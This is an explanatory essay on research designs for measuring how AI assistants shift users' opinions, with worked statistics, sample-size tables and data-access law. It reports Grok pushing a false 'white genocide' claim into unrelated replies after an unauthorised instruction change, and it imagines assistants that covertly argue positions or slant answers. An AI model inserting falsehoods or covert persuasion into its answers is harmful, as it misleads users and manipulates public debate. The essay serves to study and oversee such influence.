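Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to questions from users of the social network X. On 14 May 2025 it began raising the false claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, and the replies stopped within a few hours.

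This event has an advantage over most others because users did not have to raise the subject. In the trial on universal basic income (UBI), the assistant could make its arguments only when a suitable topic came up, and many people never encountered them. A researcher could compare people who asked Grok about sport or films shortly before the change with people who asked similar questions shortly after it. The two groups would have used Grok at different times of day, but data from earlier days could show how users at those hours normally differ.

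The exclusion restriction is more doubtful. The Independent's *Musk’s company now claims Grok’s lies of a nonexistent ‘white genocide’* (2025) reports that the United States had admitted 59 white South Africans as refugees that same week. Comparing people within a window of a few hours would remove much of the effect of that news. It would not remove the effect of the publicity about Grok itself, which probably interested people more if they had received a strange reply. The replies were also public, so people in the comparison group may have read them.

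Outcomes would be hard to measure. *Asking Grok* (2026) examined 169,137 questions to Grok, along with its replies, and found that most users had asked only one question, so most had no later conversations with Grok that could show a change of opinion. Their other posts might show one, but someone who posts about South Africa after such a reply may just be making fun of it. Many of the South Africa replies were also deleted, so a researcher would need copies made at the time. Even a successful study would measure the effect of clumsy, irrelevant remarks, which may be much less persuasive than a slanted answer to a question about South Africa.

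### Routing between models

A company can send users' questions to different models without telling them which one answered. This gives a good comparison if the company randomly assigns each account to one model and keeps it there. If the company instead chooses the model based on the question, the comparison is poor because people who ask difficult questions may differ from people who ask easy ones.

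Choosing the model at random for each question is valid but inefficient. If users each ask 20 political questions, and each question has an even chance of going to a model that leans to one side, about three quarters of users will get that model between 8 and 12 times. Most users therefore get a similar mixture, which leaves little difference in exposure from which to estimate a cumulative effect.

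Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, suggest a related way to compare two models. Both models answer the user's question, and the user sees one reply, chosen at random. The company keeps the other reply, so researchers know what the user could have read instead.

### Chance in a sampled reply

A single model's responses also vary randomly. At each step, the model calculates a probability for every possible next piece of text, and the software usually picks one by a random draw. The draw depends on the user only through the model's input, which includes any hidden instructions and stored memories. Sequential ignorability therefore holds for researchers who have the complete input, despite Fresh and Shin's doubts.

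Athey and colleagues call each such reply a micro experiment, an experiment on one person. An invented example shows how researchers could combine many of them. Suppose that an assistant sometimes mentions fraud when people ask about postal voting. Of 1,000 suspicious users, whose questions invite the subject, 80% get a reply that mentions it, compared with 20% of 1,000 trusting users. Without the mention, support for postal voting would average 40 out of 100 among suspicious users and 70 among trusting ones. The mention lowers support by 2 points in both groups. The averages are then

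with the mention: (800 × 38 + 200 × 68) / 1,000 = 44

without it: (200 × 40 + 800 × 70) / 1,000 = 64

The raw gap is 20 points, ten times the true effect, because suspicious users got the mention more often. To correct this, researchers count each person 1/P times, where P is that person's probability of getting the kind of reply they got. The 800 suspicious users who saw the mention count as 800/0.8 = 1,000 people, and the 200 trusting users who saw it count as 200/0.2 = 1,000. The averages become 53 and 55, which differ by the correct 2 points.

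The company can calculate P if it stores the probabilities. Otherwise, Athey and colleagues propose running the model repeatedly on the same input and counting how often the feature appears. They also propose checking these replays against the real replies. Among conversations where 30% of the replays mention fraud, about 30% of the real replies should mention it too. The check would fail if the company had changed the model in the meantime. Outsiders usually could not run the replays because they lack the complete input. Researchers also have to leave out conversations where the assistant would always or never mention fraud.

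A single random draw selects the mention of fraud together with the reply's length and tone, so the method does not solve the problem of bundling. Athey and colleagues therefore estimate the average effect of replies with the feature, as the assistant writes them. That estimate can help a company decide whether to make such replies more common, but it does not show that the word "fraud" changed anyone's mind. Researchers could look only at pairs of possible replies that match in length and tone, where one mentions fraud and the other does not, though such pairs may be rare and can still differ in unmeasured ways.

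One reply also has a small effect. In the UBI trial, a whole conversation containing covert arguments moved opinions by about 0.03 standard deviations. Detecting an effect of that size would require surveying around 17,000 people who received each kind of reply, even if both kinds were equally likely.

### Records that could stand in for prior interest

The split-door criterion used direct visits to a product's page as a sign of demand that the recommendation link had not caused. The nearest equivalent for an assistant is what people ask before they read a changed answer. An update that makes the assistant favour rent control cannot affect the first question someone asks about housing afterwards, unless they have heard about the change elsewhere. A rise in these first questions would suggest that events outside the assistant had made people more interested in housing. Later questions are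 less useful because earlier answers may have prompted them.

Web searches could serve the same purpose if they date from before the update, since later searches may follow from something the assistant wrote. But neither searches nor questions reliably show which side a person favours, so an opinion recorded before the update is better.

Researchers can also ask about issues the update did not affect. If it changed the assistant's answers about rent control but not about property taxes, opinions on property taxes should stay the same in both groups. If they change too, a housing crisis or a political campaign may have affected the groups differently. It is hard to choose a suitable issue. Asking about nuclear power would not detect the effect of a housing crisis, but opinions on property taxes might change because of what people learned about rent control.

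Athey and colleagues offer another test, which uses a reply that the model could have produced but the user never saw. That reply cannot influence anyone. If its features still predict users' opinions after researchers account for the replies users did see, something else must connect those features to the opinions, such as how users phrased their questions.

These checks need to be precise. Finding "no detectable change" in opinions on property taxes, with a margin of error of 0.05 SD, is of little use to researchers looking for an average effect of 0.005 SD.

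### A staged update linked to a survey

This invented design combines the more promising elements. Tests show that a company's new version of its assistant favours rent control in answers where the old version was balanced. The company plans to release it anyway, and agrees to give it to a random half of accounts six weeks before the rest. A survey firm has a panel of people who have agreed to link their survey answers to their assistant accounts.

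Before the release, the firm asks panel members about rent control, property taxes and a dozen other subjects, so the purpose is not obvious. The company then assigns accounts at random. During the six weeks, software checks the conversations in both groups for arguments in favour of rent control and reports only a yes or no for each person. At the end, the firm repeats its questions to everyone, including people who stopped using the assistant.

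Suppose 1% of people with the old version encountered such an argument, compared with 6% with the new one. The first stage is 5 percentage points. If encountering the argument moves opinions by 0.1 SD, the intent-to-treat effect (ITT) is 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 SD. Dividing the ITT by the first stage gives back the local average treatment effect (LATE) of 0.1 SD.

An update usually changes more than one thing. If the new version is also friendlier or better informed, it might affect opinions on housing through answers that the software does not count. The cleanest comparison would use two copies of the new version that differ only in how they discuss rent control. This would be an ordinary randomised experiment, and a company willing to provide both copies would have little reason not to run it.

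### How many people it would take

For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (π × δ)² ≈ 15.7 / (π × δ)²

where δ is the effect of exposure in standard deviations and π is the first stage. The table gives the result for an effect of 0.1 SD. The last column assumes that people also answered the question before the update, and that their two answers have a correlation of 0.8. Knowing the first answer then removes 64% of the variation in the second.

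| First stage | People per group | With an earlier answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (everyone's exposure changes) | 1,570 | 565 |
| 51% (the UBI trial) | 6,000 | 2,200 |
| 20% | 39,000 | 14,000 |
| 5% (the rent control update) | 628,000 | 226,000 |
| 1% | 15.7 million | 5.7 million |

Because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the first stage, a study of the rent control update needs 400 times as many people as one with full exposure. A study of the two-hour outage, with a first stage of 1 in 360, would need around 200 million people per group.

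No ordinary survey panel has 226,000 people in each group, but the company could survey only the users most likely to be affected. Suppose that a tenth of users asked about housing in the three months before the update, and that the update would change exposure for 40% of them. The survey would then need about 9,800 of these users per group, or 3,500 if each had also answered the survey earlier. To find 3,500, the company would have to search the records of roughly 35,000 users per group. The comparison would still be randomized because these users asked about housing before they were assigned to groups.

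### Weak instruments

An instrument is weak if the measured first stage could be largely due to chance. Suppose a study estimates a first stage of 2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1 to 5, and an ITT of 0.005 SD. The estimated effect of exposure is 0.25 SD if the true first stage is 2 points, and 1 SD if it is half a point. If the first stage is negative, the effect changes sign. With a weak instrument, the usual confidence intervals are unreliable, and the estimate tends to be biased towards the confounded comparison between exposed and unexposed people.

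The rent control update would not have this problem, since a few thousand accounts are enough to show that exposure rose from 1% to 6%. But its effect on average opinion would be tiny and therefore hard to detect. A study with a weak instrument can still test whether the effect on average opinion is zero, because that test does not divide by the first stage.

The small first stage would also magnify the bias from any failure of the exclusion restriction. If news reports about the update moved opinions in the treated group by another 0.005 SD, the estimated LATE would double to 0.2 SD.

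### Whom the estimate would leave out

The local average treatment effect (LATE) in this design applies to the 5% of people who encountered an argument for rent control because of the update. They brought up housing, so they may have been more interested in it or less certain about it than other people.

The estimate also leaves out the assistant's indirect influence. If someone repeats the assistant's argument to a partner who has the old version, the partner's opinion may change too, which makes the two groups more alike and the measured effect too small. Because both groups have an assistant, the design measures only the effect of changing its lean on one issue for six weeks.

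### Who holds the data

The company that runs an assistant knows which version each account had and what the assistant wrote, but it seldom knows what users believe or how they vote. Survey firms ask about opinions but usually cannot see the conversations. Purchases are easier to study because a retailer with its own assistant, such as Amazon, has both the conversations and the orders. Outsiders can ask users to download and donate their chat histories, but these may not show which hidden instructions or test group applied to the account.

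The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to request non-public data from very large online platforms and search engines, meaning services with at least 45 million monthly EU users that the European Commission has designated. The research must concern systemic risks, which include negative effects on elections and public debate, or the measures companies take against them. The Commission's detailed 2025 rules list A/B test results as an example of data researchers can request, and these would be particularly useful for measuring an assistant's influence.

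X is a designated platform, so its public exchanges with Grok are a plausible subject for a request. A separate chatbot app fits the Act's definitions less well. The Act defines an online platform as a service that spreads users' information to the public, and a private conversation is not spread to the public. It defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites. An assistant that searches the web might qualify, but it is less clear that the right to request data would extend to conversations in which it did not search. Even a successful request would provide only data that the company already has, and researchers could not use it to make the company randomise an update or survey its users.

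### Privacy and consent

People tell assistants about their illnesses, relationships and politics, and removing names from a conversation may not hide who wrote it. EU data protection law gives extra protection to information about health and political opinions. In the rent control design, researchers outside the company would receive only each person's group, whether they were exposed, and their survey answers. The researchers would still need to check the software's accuracy, and could use transcripts from a smaller number of people who agreed to share them.

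Asking for consent affects who takes part, since people who agree to link their accounts to a survey may trust technology more than others do. If the request mentions political influence, participants may also watch for it. A general description of the research makes this less likely, but it has to be honest enough for people to understand what they are agreeing to.

A natural experiment has an ethical advantage when the company would have made the change anyway, because the researcher does not expose anyone to influence. That advantage disappears if a company deliberately slants an assistant as an experiment. Participants in the UBI trial had at least agreed that they might see persuasive material, but ordinary users would not know about the slant. It would be more defensible for a company that discovers a slant to correct it for randomly chosen accounts first and for everyone else soon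 afterwards. This would be reasonable for a mild slant on rent control, but not if the assistant was encouraging people to harm themselves, because any avoidable delay would then be wrong.

### Tests run by companies and analysed by outsiders

Companies already have the systems to run a better study than most natural experiments. *Enabling Creative Exploration for Vibe Design Agents* (Zhang, Bui and colleagues, 2026) describes a 54-day test at Google Labs of an AI agent that designs screens for apps and websites. Software assigned each person to one of 1,000 groups using their account identifier. A tenth of the groups got the ordinary agent, and another tenth got a version that varied its designs more. The test covered 3.39 million tasks.

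Halfway through the study, Google replaced the underlying model. Among people with the ordinary agent, the rate of server errors fell from 1.303% to 0.328%, but Zhang and colleagues do not attribute the drop to the new model, because the number of users and the time of year had also changed. Comparing the two versions of the agent was still fair, since both groups went through the upgrade at the same time. Users of the two versions asked for corrections at almost the same rate, 38.05% with the more varied designs and 37.91% without.

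The more varied designs had 1.3% fewer daily users in total. Zhang and colleagues cannot tell whether people left or the groups differed slightly from the start. A test of political influence would have to distinguish between these explanations, because people who dislike a slanted assistant may stop using it, and the company's logs would then contain only those who stayed.

Google's test measured ratings, corrections and speed, but not beliefs. Adding a survey to measure beliefs would be fairly cheap compared with building an assistant, but companies have reasons to present the results selectively. They might publicize strong influence on shopping to attract advertisers, but play down strong influence on politics to avoid attention from regulators. Outside researchers should therefore publish their plan before the test starts, receive the survey answers directly from the survey firm, and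 have the right to publish whatever they find. They should also be able to question the assistant from test accounts in both groups, to confirm that the two versions differ as the company says.
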